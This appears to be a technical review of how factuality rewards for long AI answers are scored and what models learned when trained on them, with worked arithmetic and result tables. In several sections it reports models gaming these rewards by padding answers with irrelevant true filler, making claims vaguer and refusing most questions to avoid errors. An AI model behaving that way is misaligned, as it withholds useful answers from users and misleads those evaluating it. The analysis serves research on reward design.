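| None | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
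| A | **0.95** | 0.475 | 0.38 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| A, B | 0.925 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 1.7 | 0.855 |
| A, B, C | 0.85 | **0.638** | 0.729 | **2.1** | 0.599 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.7375 | 0.59 | **0.738** | 1.9 | 0.239 |

Only the all-or-nothing column assumes that the claims are independent. With the same knowledge of the bridge, the model does best by stating one claim under precision, three under smoothed precision or the sum, four under F1, and none under all-or-nothing.

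Four claims score best on F1 here only because K is 4. If the claims are independent, the expected score is highest with two claims at K = 2 (0.93) and with three at K = 3 (0.85). The choice of K therefore largely determines how many claims the highest-scoring answer has.

### Choosing the target, and allowing for a bad verifier

Methods differ in how they set K. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets it separately for each subject area, at the median number of facts extracted from all the tested models' answers, so a model's score depends partly on the other models' answers. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 15 scores 0.89 if the median is 12, but 0.62 if longer answers from the other models raise the median to 24. Each subject area also has a single target for questions that need very different amounts of detail. With K at 20, a correct one-claim answer to "When did the bridge open?" scores 2/21,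 or less than 0.1. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such targets brittle, because the right number of facts depends on what the user wants to know and can't be inferred from what models write.

The target is easier to justify when the task supplies the facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) studies a task in which the model receives a list of claims and must write a text that includes all of them and no others, so K is the number of claims in the list.

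The thresholds also shift if the verifier makes mistakes, because a model in training is rewarded for the claims that the verifier accepts. In the VeriScore illustration above, the verifier would accept about 73% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones. At c = 3, even a claim that is certain to be true would then have an expected score of 0.73 − 3 × 0.27, or slightly less than zero, so the model would score best by making no claims. An all-or-nothing rule that treated every rejected claim as wrong would give full marks to only about 4% of answers with ten true claims. These calculations, which assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent, suggest that a developer should measure how often the verifier rejects true claims before choosing a harsh penalty.

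### One safe claim, padding and silence

The rules differ most at the extremes. Chen and colleagues point out that an answer with one correct fact and an answer with fifty correct facts both have perfect precision, though the single fact is much easier to get right. If a model's claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance of a perfect score is 95% with one claim and about 8% with fifty. The expected precision is the same for both answers, so the model gains nothing by telling the user more. If some claims are more certain than others, the model gets the highest expected precision by stating only the most certain one.

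Adding safe but useless statements raises the score under most of the rules. This padding can raise the sum the most, because the sum has no upper limit. At c = 1, each statement that is 99% certain adds 0.98 points, so three remarks such as "Bridges carry traffic" add more than the 2.1 points available for everything the model can usefully say about the Varnholt Bridge. Under precision, padding helps as long as it is safer than the rest of the answer, but the score can't exceed 1. Under F1, it helps until the answer has K supported claims. Under all-or-nothing scoring, padding hurts because each added statement slightly lowers the chance of a perfect answer.

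Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer with no claims earns full marks because it has no false claims, unless the grader makes an exception. If empty answers score 0 instead, the best strategy is to make a single safe claim. Precision is 0/0 for an empty answer, so it needs a convention, such as VeriScore's score of zero. The sum also gives an empty answer zero, but silence can then be the best choice, as it is at c = 1 for a question about only the length of the span. That seems reasonable if the model says that it doesn't know.

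### Why vague claims score well

A model can also make each claim vaguer without changing the number of claims. "It opened in 1998 or 1999" is true whenever "It opened in 1998" is true, and in some other cases too, so it is at least as probable. Logicians call the vaguer statement weaker because it rules out less. The table shows what happens when the model replaces its claim about the span with weaker ones. The probabilities after the first row are invented for the example.

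| Claim about the main span | Probability | Expected precision | Expected sum, c = 1 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 412 metres long | 0.4 | 0.74 | 1.9 | 0.24 |
| It is between 400 and 425 metres long | 0.6 | 0.79 | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| It is more than 300 metres long | 0.9 | 0.86 | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| It is more than 100 metres long | 0.99 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.59 |

Smoothed precision and F1 rise in the same way, because all five rules use only the labels and the number of claims. With the number fixed, the expected score rises as the claims become more probable. None of the rules accounts for how informative a claim is to the user.

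When marks are summed, a developer who raises the error penalty c to discourage guessing also raises the reward for vagueness. Replacing a claim of probability p with a weaker one of probability q gains (1 + c)(q − p) points on average. For the change from "412 metres" to "more than 100 metres", the gain is 1.18 points at c = 1 and 2.36 at c = 3. A response can also gain marks by restating a claim in weaker forms. "In 1931", "in the 1930s" and "in the twentieth century" count as three supported claims unless the decomposer merges them.

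A model that can't decide between 1998 and 1999 should say "1998 or 1999", and a grader that penalized this answer would teach the model to guess. But the five rules give a higher mark to the vague answer even when the model is 98% sure of the year.

A grader can correct for this by giving fewer points for weaker claims. Suppose the exact year earns 1 point if right, a two-year range earns 0.7 if it contains the right year, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the range has a 98% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.69. A model then scores better on average by stating the exact year if it is 90% sure of it, but by giving the range if it is only 50% sure. The hard part is choosing the point values. Dates and lengths have natural scales, but it is much less clear how many points "Voss was involved in the design" should earn compared with "Voss designed it".

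### Paying for relevance

The remedies in use mostly add something to the score that the labels leave out. Chen and colleagues combine three terms:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

The first term is smoothed precision. The second rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each fact adds less than the one before. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's, and 0 otherwise. The developers choose λ and μ, the weights on detail and on W. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

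The detail term lowers the threshold for adding a claim. For an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20, the next claim needs a probability above 0.71 under smoothed precision alone. The threshold falls to 0.63 if λ is 0.1 and to 0.43 if λ is 0.5, so at 0.5 the model would gain by adding some claims that are probably false. (These values of λ are illustrative, and the logarithm is natural.) The weight on detail has to be large enough to prevent one-fact answers but small enough not to encourage guessing.

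The comparison with the reference answer is meant to catch irrelevant detail. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Its answers would be accurate and detailed, so only the third term would count against them. But W is a single yes or no for the whole answer, so it can't show which claims are irrelevant, and an answer that has already won the comparison gains nothing by becoming more relevant. The detail term has no upper limit. If λ and μ are equal, going from 20 supported claims to 62 adds about 1.1 times λ, slightly more than winning the comparison does.

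### Paying for the expected facts

A grader can instead list the facts that a good answer should contain and measure recall as the share of them that the answer covers. F1 at K, by contrast, counts any supported claim towards recall, even an irrelevant one. Jafari and colleagues build the list by retrieving documents for the question, extracting facts from them and merging duplicates.

Such a list also counters vagueness, because it reverses the direction of the check. Measuring precision tests whether the evidence implies the claim, which a weak claim passes easily, while measuring recall tests whether the answer states or implies the listed fact. "It opened in the 1930s" does not imply "It opened in 1931", so the vague answer earns nothing for that item. This works only if the verifier requires the answer to state or imply the fact, since the vague answer is still *consistent* with the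 list.

The researchers tested six language models on biographies and two sets of more varied questions. On LongFact, one of these sets, the lists averaged 7.4 facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the listed facts, with a precision of 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote about 38 claims and covered 42.6%, with a precision of 38.6%. Gemini wrote about 22 more claims per answer, but its recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

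The weakness of this approach is that the list may be incomplete. In those tests the retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the models' claims, and the biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a precision of only 8%. Amatya and colleagues measured 35% with web evidence, though they used different questions and a different verifier. If the retrieved documents are too few to confirm most of what a model writes, they are probably also too few to yield a complete list of what it should have written. A model trained on recall against such a list would learn to write what those documents contain.

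Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, take the list from the model itself. They sample eight answers to each question from the starting model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones after removing duplicates and unimportant items. During training, the grader marks each item on this checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two of the rewards are

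recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

Suppose an answer gets six of ten items right, gets one wrong and leaves out three. Its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 6/7, or about 0.86. Attempting a missing item can raise recall but not lower it, though it may lower precision. In one version of the reward, recall has a weight of 1/3 and precision 2/3, so the attempt raises the expected reward if the model has more than about a 61% chance of getting the item right. With equal weights, the threshold is 48%.

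This checklist includes only facts the model has stated in at least one of its eight samples, so it shouldn't push the model to invent facts to fill gaps, but it also gives no credit for a fact missing from all eight, however important that fact is to the user. Claims outside the checklist need another check. Li and colleagues train a separate model to score each claim from 0 to 1 for truthfulness and then average the scores, which, like plain precision, rewards keeping only the safest claims. In a variant that scores only the claims outside the checklist, an answer with no such claims gets the full truthfulness reward. An empty answer would also get that reward, but nothing for recall or precision.

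### Weights for importance, and a price for length

Not every fact on a list matters equally. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question, r, and for how central it is to the topic, s. The weight of the fact is

α · (r − 1)/4 + β · (s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all the facts on the list.

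Suppose the list for a question about the length of the Varnholt Bridge has three facts. The span's length is rated 5 and 5, the opening year 3 and 4, and the paint colour 1 and 2. With α and β both at 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.625 and 0.125. An answer that gives the year and the colour covers two of the three facts, but its weighted recall is only 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

Weights can also encourage guessing where errors matter most. If a true claim adds w points to the score and a false one subtracts c, stating a claim raises the expected score whenever its probability of being true is above c/(w + c). With c = 1, this threshold is 0.5 for an ordinary claim with a weight of 1, but only 0.25 for a claim with a weight of 3. The model would then gain, on average, by stating that the span is 412 metres long, even though it thinks this is probably false. Multiplying the penalty by the same weight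 restores the threshold to 0.5. A grader that applies weights to recall but not to errors leaves the incentive to guess in place.

Another remedy is to deduct points for length. In HealthBench, graders mark answers to health questions against lists of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI's July 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. This reverses the ranking of two earlier models. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, drops from 64.2 to 50.9, while GPT-5, whose answers averaged 2,904, drops from 63.1 to 57.7.

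At that rate, an extra 100-character sentence loses 0.6 points, so it helps only if it raises the score for the criteria by more than that. This deals with padding more directly than a relevance judge does. But the penalty is the same for a useful warning about side effects as for a platitude, and the easiest way to shorten a precise sentence may be to make it vague.

### The share of false claims and the share of flawed answers

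The choice between these rules also affects how companies report errors. The share of false claims is 1 minus precision, calculated over all the claims in a set of answers. The share of answers with at least one error is 1 minus the average all-or-nothing score. If each claim has a probability e of being false and the claims are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains an error is

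1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If errors are independent, ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true leave a 40% chance of at least one error, and 30 claims leave a 79% chance. But errors may cluster, because a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong. For answers with ten claims and a 5% error rate per claim, the share of answers containing an error could be as low as 5%, if the errors always occur together, or as high as 50%, if no answer has more than one.

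Models can also rank differently on the two figures. In the GPT-5 system card, o3 had a slightly smaller share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a larger share of responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). One possible reason is that o3's answers were longer, with 7.7 correct claims per response against 6.8 for GPT-4o. The differences are small and could be noise.

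The independence formula predicts that about 70% of o3's responses would contain an error, given the same figures of a 12.7% error rate per claim and roughly nine claims per response. The reported rate is much lower, at 22.0%, partly because it counts only major errors and perhaps also because errors cluster. The chart doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

OpenAI's later reports vary in which figure they use. *GPT-5.2*, a system card from December 2025, describes both the claim figure and the response figure, and again counts only major errors for the latter. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, and notes that error rates per claim are far lower because most responses contain many claims. The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 uses only the response figure, on conversations in which users had flagged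 a factual error. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, reports both figures and counts a response as flawed if it has any factual error, major or not. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, goes back to the response figure on user-flagged conversations. Because the prompts and the definition of an error both change, readers can't follow a trend from one card to the next.

Relative improvements need the same care. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new model than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The implied fall in false claims depends on how many claims the answers contain. Suppose a developer cuts the error rate per claim by 60%, from 5% to 2%, and errors are independent. The share of answers with an error then falls from 40% to 18% (a 54% cut) if each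 answer has ten claims, but from 92% to 64% (a 31% cut) if each has fifty. Writing shorter answers can also lower the error rate per response, and adding safe statements can lower the rate per claim, even if the model is no more accurate on the same claims.

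## What models learned under all-or-nothing and fractional rewards

Several teams have trained models on all-or-nothing and fractional rewards, and their results only partly match the arithmetic of the scoring rules. The arithmetic shows which answers score best, but a model may not learn to give them, because real training runs stop early, start from a model with existing tendencies and rely on verifiers that make mistakes.

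Two of the main papers have first authors named Chen. Xilun Chen and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used a fractional reward, while Tong Chen and colleagues, at the University of Washington and two other institutions, used an all-or-nothing reward.

### Training on precision, detail and relevance

The Meta-led team's reward is smoothed precision plus bonuses for detail (with weight λ) and relevance (with weight μ). The team had Llama 4 write 7,000 factual questions in the style of real user prompts. For each of 3,000 questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers, reasoning in writing before each one, and the team trained it to imitate the most precise answer. The team then used reinforcement learning on the other 4,000 questions, with four answers per question. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, so the team built a parallel version that took less than five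 seconds.

The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer above the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
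| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Xilun Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. An evaluator who looked only at the claim counts would have mistaken this padding for progress. Adding the relevance term to the precision-only reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. The team chose that version as its main model, so its headline result comes from a reward with no detail term. With λ at 0.1, the answers contained the most supported claims, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

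The team did not have people check the results, but it used different judge models in training (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and testing (GPT-4o). This makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned to produce outputs that one judge scores highly.

Training on precision can also make answers less detailed. Li and colleagues used FActScore as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. On LongWiki, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 53.2% to 64.7% and recall fell from 50.3% to 47.2%. On two other test sets, a judge preferred the new answers only about 30% of the time. When the researchers added a reward for the number of claims, LongWiki recall rose to 61.6%, precision was 56.8%, and the win rates on those two sets rose to 70% and 62%. A bonus for detail helped here but hurt in the Meta-led experiment. The starting models may explain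 this difference, since a bonus for more claims helps most when the original answers are too short.

The trade-off was larger when Li and colleagues rewarded a base model mainly for the average truthfulness of its claims, as judged by a separate scoring model. Precision on LongWiki rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%, and the win rates on the other two sets were 37% and 15%. The reward also penalized excessive length, which may have contributed to the trade-off.

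### A reward for answers without contradictions

Tong Chen and colleagues call their method Binary RAR, short for binary retrieval-augmented reward. A verifier, the language model Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole answer and eight passages from the web. It gives 0 if it finds a clear contradiction between the answer and the passages, and 1 otherwise. Under its instructions, omissions are not errors, and information absent from the passages is acceptable if nothing contradicts it.

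The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, the team searched the web using the response recorded in WildChat and saved up to ten pages. They discarded prompts with fewer than three pages. The model in training did not have access to these pages. It generated eight answers to each prompt, and training typically ran for 2,000 steps.

The team compared this with four other ways of training Qwen3-8B. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate the answer with the highest VeriScore precision. Preference training used pairs of answers, one much more precise than the other. The other two methods used reinforcement learning, with either a general quality rating or VeriScore precision as the reward. In the table, the long-answer error is the share of claims without support, and the short-answer error is the share of questions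 the model got wrong. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Training | Error, long answers | Error, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Supervised | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
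| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR's error rate on long answers was only three points lower than the VeriScore reward's. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points and the Binary RAR model lost less than one. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the gap in long-answer error was wider (37.7% for Binary RAR and 46.9% for VeriScore), and the gap in AlpacaEval was narrower (43.0 for Binary RAR and 38.4 for VeriScore, from a starting score of 41.7).

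In the biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The improvement therefore came from cutting the other claims, from about 21 to 5. These are averages, so the correct claims may not be the same ones as before, but the model was clearly not deleting at random.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, an answer with no claims scores highest, but the model still writes 13.6 claims per biography. One reason is the drift penalty, which keeps the model close to its old behaviour. Another is that the verifier rejects a claim only when the evidence contradicts it, so claims the evidence doesn't address still pass.

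The test of long answers was, if anything, closer to the VeriScore reward. Like VeriScore, and unlike Binary RAR, it counted a claim as an error unless the retrieved passages supported it. The model trained with Binary RAR still did slightly better, but the team stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps because its scores on other benchmarks were getting worse.

### Why "I don't know" earns full marks

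"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. A specific answer with probability p of being right earns about p on average. Abstaining therefore has at least as high an expected reward as answering, even on a question the model would get right 99% of the time. If the reward were all that mattered, the model could refuse every question without lowering its expected reward.

The drift penalty changes this. In the exact solution to the training objective, two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. Suppose the starting model answers one question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 38% of the time, and says "I don't know" 2% of the time. On a harder question the figures are 1%, 97% and 2%. If training removes the wrong answers and leaves the odds between correct answers and abstentions unchanged, the model gets the first question right 97%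 of the time and abstains 3% of the time. On the harder question it is right 33% of the time and abstains 67% of the time. Although the reward has no term for difficulty, the model abstains more on hard questions because it rarely answered them correctly before training.

The trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, and on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. This means that, as a share of all PopQA questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% and right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the team told the model to guess every time, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

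The same calculation shows why short answers become more common. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 3 claims passes 86% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. Removing the answers that fail therefore multiplies the ratio of short answers to long ones by about four.

The exact solution doesn't explain why the model wrote brief, uninformative answers with β at 0.001 but not at 0.003. A reward of 1 multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(1/β), which is so large at both settings that almost no wrong answers would survive. The difference probably comes from the path training takes, since a model under a weaker penalty can drift towards short answers long before it nears the exact solution. The paper also lists 0.001 as the setting for its main Qwen3-8B model, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Early stopping may explain this,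 because the team ended a run if the model lost more than 10% on any of its general benchmarks.

### Is it the all-or-nothing rule that helps?

Binary RAR does not show that all-or-nothing rewards are better than fractional ones, because the two rewards it compares differ in more than how they combine the marks. Both use Qwen3-32B as the verifier, but with different instructions and different passages, and only VeriScore splits the answer into claims. They also treat gaps in the evidence differently. If the evidence supports five of an answer's ten claims and does not address the other five, Binary RAR gives the answer 1 and VeriScore gives it 0.5. If the evidence supported four claims, contradicted one and did not address the other five, the scores would be 0 and 0.4.

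Tong Chen and colleagues tested three variants to find out which features mattered.

| Reward | What the verifier judges | A claim the evidence doesn't address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | Whole answer | Passes | 1 or 0 |
| VeriScore | Each claim | Fails | Share of claims with support |
| Binary VeriScore | Each claim | Fails | 1 or 0, with the cut-off at a share of one half |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Each claim | Passes | Share of claims without a contradiction |
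| Rating-based RAR | Whole answer | Passes | 0 to 10 |

All three variants had drawbacks that Binary RAR avoided. With Binary VeriScore, the reward was still sensitive to the answer's style, and general quality fell. With the conflict-only version, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. With the rating, the model learned to write in styles that the verifier tended to rate highly. The team concluded that Binary RAR works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives only a pass or fail.

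The variants support that conclusion less firmly than they seem to. Binary VeriScore gives full marks even when just over half of an answer's claims have support, so it isn't an all-or-nothing reward. The 0-to-10 rating measures how confident the verifier is that the answer contains no error, so a 7 means a fairly confident pass and is weak evidence of what share of the answer is right. No variant checks each claim for contradictions and gives 1 only if every claim passes. Comparing such a variant with the conflict-only version would change only the rule for combining the marks.

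The VeriScore baseline was also a weak version of a fractional reward. Tong Chen and colleagues describe it as the percentage of correct claims, with no term for relevance. The Meta-led team had already found that rewarding precision alone lowers the win rate and that adding a small relevance term restores it. The fall in AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 may therefore show only that a fractional reward needs a relevance term. Binary RAR has less need for one because irrelevant true statements don't increase the reward.

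### A second comparison, with nearly equal results

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with both rewards in *Only Say What You Know*. Their VeriScore reward did include terms for detail and relevance. They scored the results with VeriScore's F1 on five test sets. The last column shows their own method without its optional final stage.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Own method |
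|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Results under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward is consistently ahead. Training with either one makes almost no difference to the two smaller Qwen models. The Llama models did improve, but by writing more rather than by making fewer mistakes. With Binary RAR, Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 67.7% to 81.0%, while its precision barely changed, from 62.9% to 62.6%.

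Two models can have similar F1 scores even if one has higher precision and the other higher recall. Qwen3-8B shows a slight sign of this. It had 60.3% precision and 78.0% recall when trained with the VeriScore reward, and 62.7% precision and 76.2% recall with Binary RAR. Nearly all of the gap in precision came from one test set, Factory. On the other four, precision differed by no more than a point.

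These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tong Chen and colleagues, who found that Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's error rate on biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the same model's precision on biographies was 30.7% before training with Binary RAR and 29.6% after. The two teams used different systems to check the claims, but that seems unlikely to explain why one saw a gain of 30 points and the other saw none. It seems more likely that Luo and colleagues' training run barely changed the model. They ran both rewards as baselines for their own method, and researchers often put less effort into tuning baselines. The near tie between the rewards is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good, but the experiment does show that another team can train on the same reward without getting the large gain.

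### Training on the parts instead of the total

Luo and colleagues judge each step of a model's reasoning separately instead of giving the whole answer a single score. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer to each of 5,000 questions. VeriScore then checks the claims in each step. A step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold, and thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. Next, GPT-5 rewrites the answer using only facts from the reliable steps. Finally, the researchers train the model to produce the reasoning, a reliability label for each step, and the rewritten answer. At test time, the model labels the steps itself.

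In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. After training, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, and its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. In an optional last stage, a larger model trained in the same way guides the smaller one word by word. This raised recall to 76.8% and lowered precision slightly to 69.7%. With this method, Qwen3-8B's answers were 63% shorter, which means that much of the text it dropped had contributed few supported facts.

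Both parts of the method seem to matter. Qwen3-14B's average F1 was 73.1 with the full method, 69.7 without the reliability labels, and 68.0 when it was trained on the original answers with the labels. The untrained model scored 67.5.

One possible reason for the gains is a more specific training signal. A single score covers true and false sentences alike, while a rewritten answer shows the model which sentences to leave out. The method still judges reliability by a fractional score for each step, so it depends on VeriScore's verdicts as much as the fractional rewards do.

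### Five methods on one model

Each of these teams chose its own models, data and tests. Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them all in the same way. FLAME learns from pairs of answers ranked partly by precision, and FactAlign from answers and sentences labelled good or bad. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning designed for short questions. FactGRPO is their name for the method of Xilun Chen and colleagues. These are the results for biographies:

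| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

Across two sets of long answers and two of short ones, the researchers found only two statistically significant gains, both on biographies after they removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision improved, and FactGRPO's F1 rose by 1.7 points, but the F1 gain was no longer significant when they raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23.

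FAITH has the highest precision in the table because its biographies averaged only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. Making one safe claim is an easy way to get high precision, but the model probably didn't learn to do this from the reward. Its answers were already three words long after the supervised stage, in which it imitated short answers to quiz questions, and reinforcement learning didn't change their length.

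Amatya and colleagues also found that the FactGRPO reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which they call filler. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it wasn't sure it had any information about him, then described what garden designers do. The answer got 0.93 for smoothed precision and 0 for relevance. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, which is too little to offset such a high precision score. This example comes from a run without the relevance term, but a second run that included it showed the same pattern.

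It is less clear that training made the padding worse. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers (36% to 46%). The reward gives credit for padding, but the model had not visibly learned to exploit this in this short run.

KnowRL shows how much the outcome can depend on details other than the reward. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing is better whenever p is below 2/3. In a separate attempt to reproduce the experiment, five runs used the same scores for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Four ended with the model refusing at least 96% of the time. The fifth, which used the published learning rate and a supervised stage beforehand, ended with it refusing 0.2% of the time.

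KnowRL's released model declined to answer 93% of 500 short questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the measure excludes refusals.

These null results have limits. To save computing power, Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters, which are extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. They trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, 11% of the published number, and its average reward hardly changed. A longer run might have come closer to the published gains. The model released by FactAlign's developers did beat its starting model in the researchers' tests, with supported claims per answer rising from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones falling from 14.7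 to 12.0. Binary RAR was not among the five methods, so the baseline runs by Luo and colleagues are the main outside check on it.

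## When one part of an answer depends on another

The rules so far mark each part of an answer separately and then combine the marks, but the value of one part often depends on another. Suppose an answer says that the Varnholt Bridge has a main span of 412 metres, cites a survey for the figure, and concludes that the span is longer than the 400-metre span of a nearby bridge. If the real figure is 380 metres, the citation supports a false number and the comparison is wrong. Similarly, a proof step is worth little if it relies on an earlier step that failed. Some criteria also apply only in certain cases. For example, a health answer should lose marks for omitting a note of uncertainty only if it gives medical advice.

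If a grader multiplies the marks for each part, one failure reduces the score to zero, as if every part were essential to every other. Averaging the marks ignores any dependence between parts. In most answers, some parts depend on others and some don't.

### Averaging many noisy checks

Dash and colleagues, at the company Cohere, compare the two extremes for prompts that contain several requirements. In their method, Soft-RLVR, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of K yes-or-no items, and a verifier checks the answer against each one. Let Yₖ be 1 if the answer really meets item k and 0 if it doesn't. Then

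strict target: S = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Y_K

partial-credit target: M = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_K)/K

relaxation gap: Δ = M − S

The gap is zero if the answer meets every item or none, and largest for near misses. An answer that meets five of six items has S = 0 and M = 0.83, so the gap Δ is 0.83. Dash and colleagues treat the strict target as the ideal, so they see partial credit as a distortion.

The distortion can be worth accepting because verifiers make mistakes. If a verifier checks K items and its errors on them are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). Let p be the probability that one overall judgment accepts a correct answer, q the probability that it rejects an incorrect one, and p′ and q′ the corresponding probabilities for a single item. The table gives the mean squared error of each score against the strict target.

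| Answer | One overall judgment | Average of K item checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − p | (1 − p′)² + p′(1 − p′)/K |
| Incorrect | 1 − q | At most (1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ)² + 1/(4K) |

For a correct answer, averaging is at least as accurate whenever p′ is at least p. For an incorrect answer, the result depends on the gap, and adding items can't make up for a large one.

Dash and colleagues estimated these probabilities for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at p = 0.48, q = 0.66, p′ = 0.87 and q′ = 0.72. With six items, averaging cuts the error from 0.52 to 0.03 on a correct answer and from 0.34 to 0.26 on an answer that meets only two items. But it raises the error to 0.62 on an answer that meets five, because that answer scores about 0.77 on average and the strict target is 0.

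Averaging can still be better for training, which depends on the differences between answers' scores. With averaging, the correct answer's expected score is about 0.10 higher than the near miss's, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.14. With a single overall judgment, the expected difference is 0.14, but the standard deviation is almost 0.5. Averaging therefore ranks the two answers correctly more often if the verifier's errors are independent.

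The researchers trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

| Reward | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.9% |
| Overall judgment, GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% |
| Checklist average, GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% |
| Overall judgment, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% |
| Checklist average, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% |
| Rule-based program | 88.9% |

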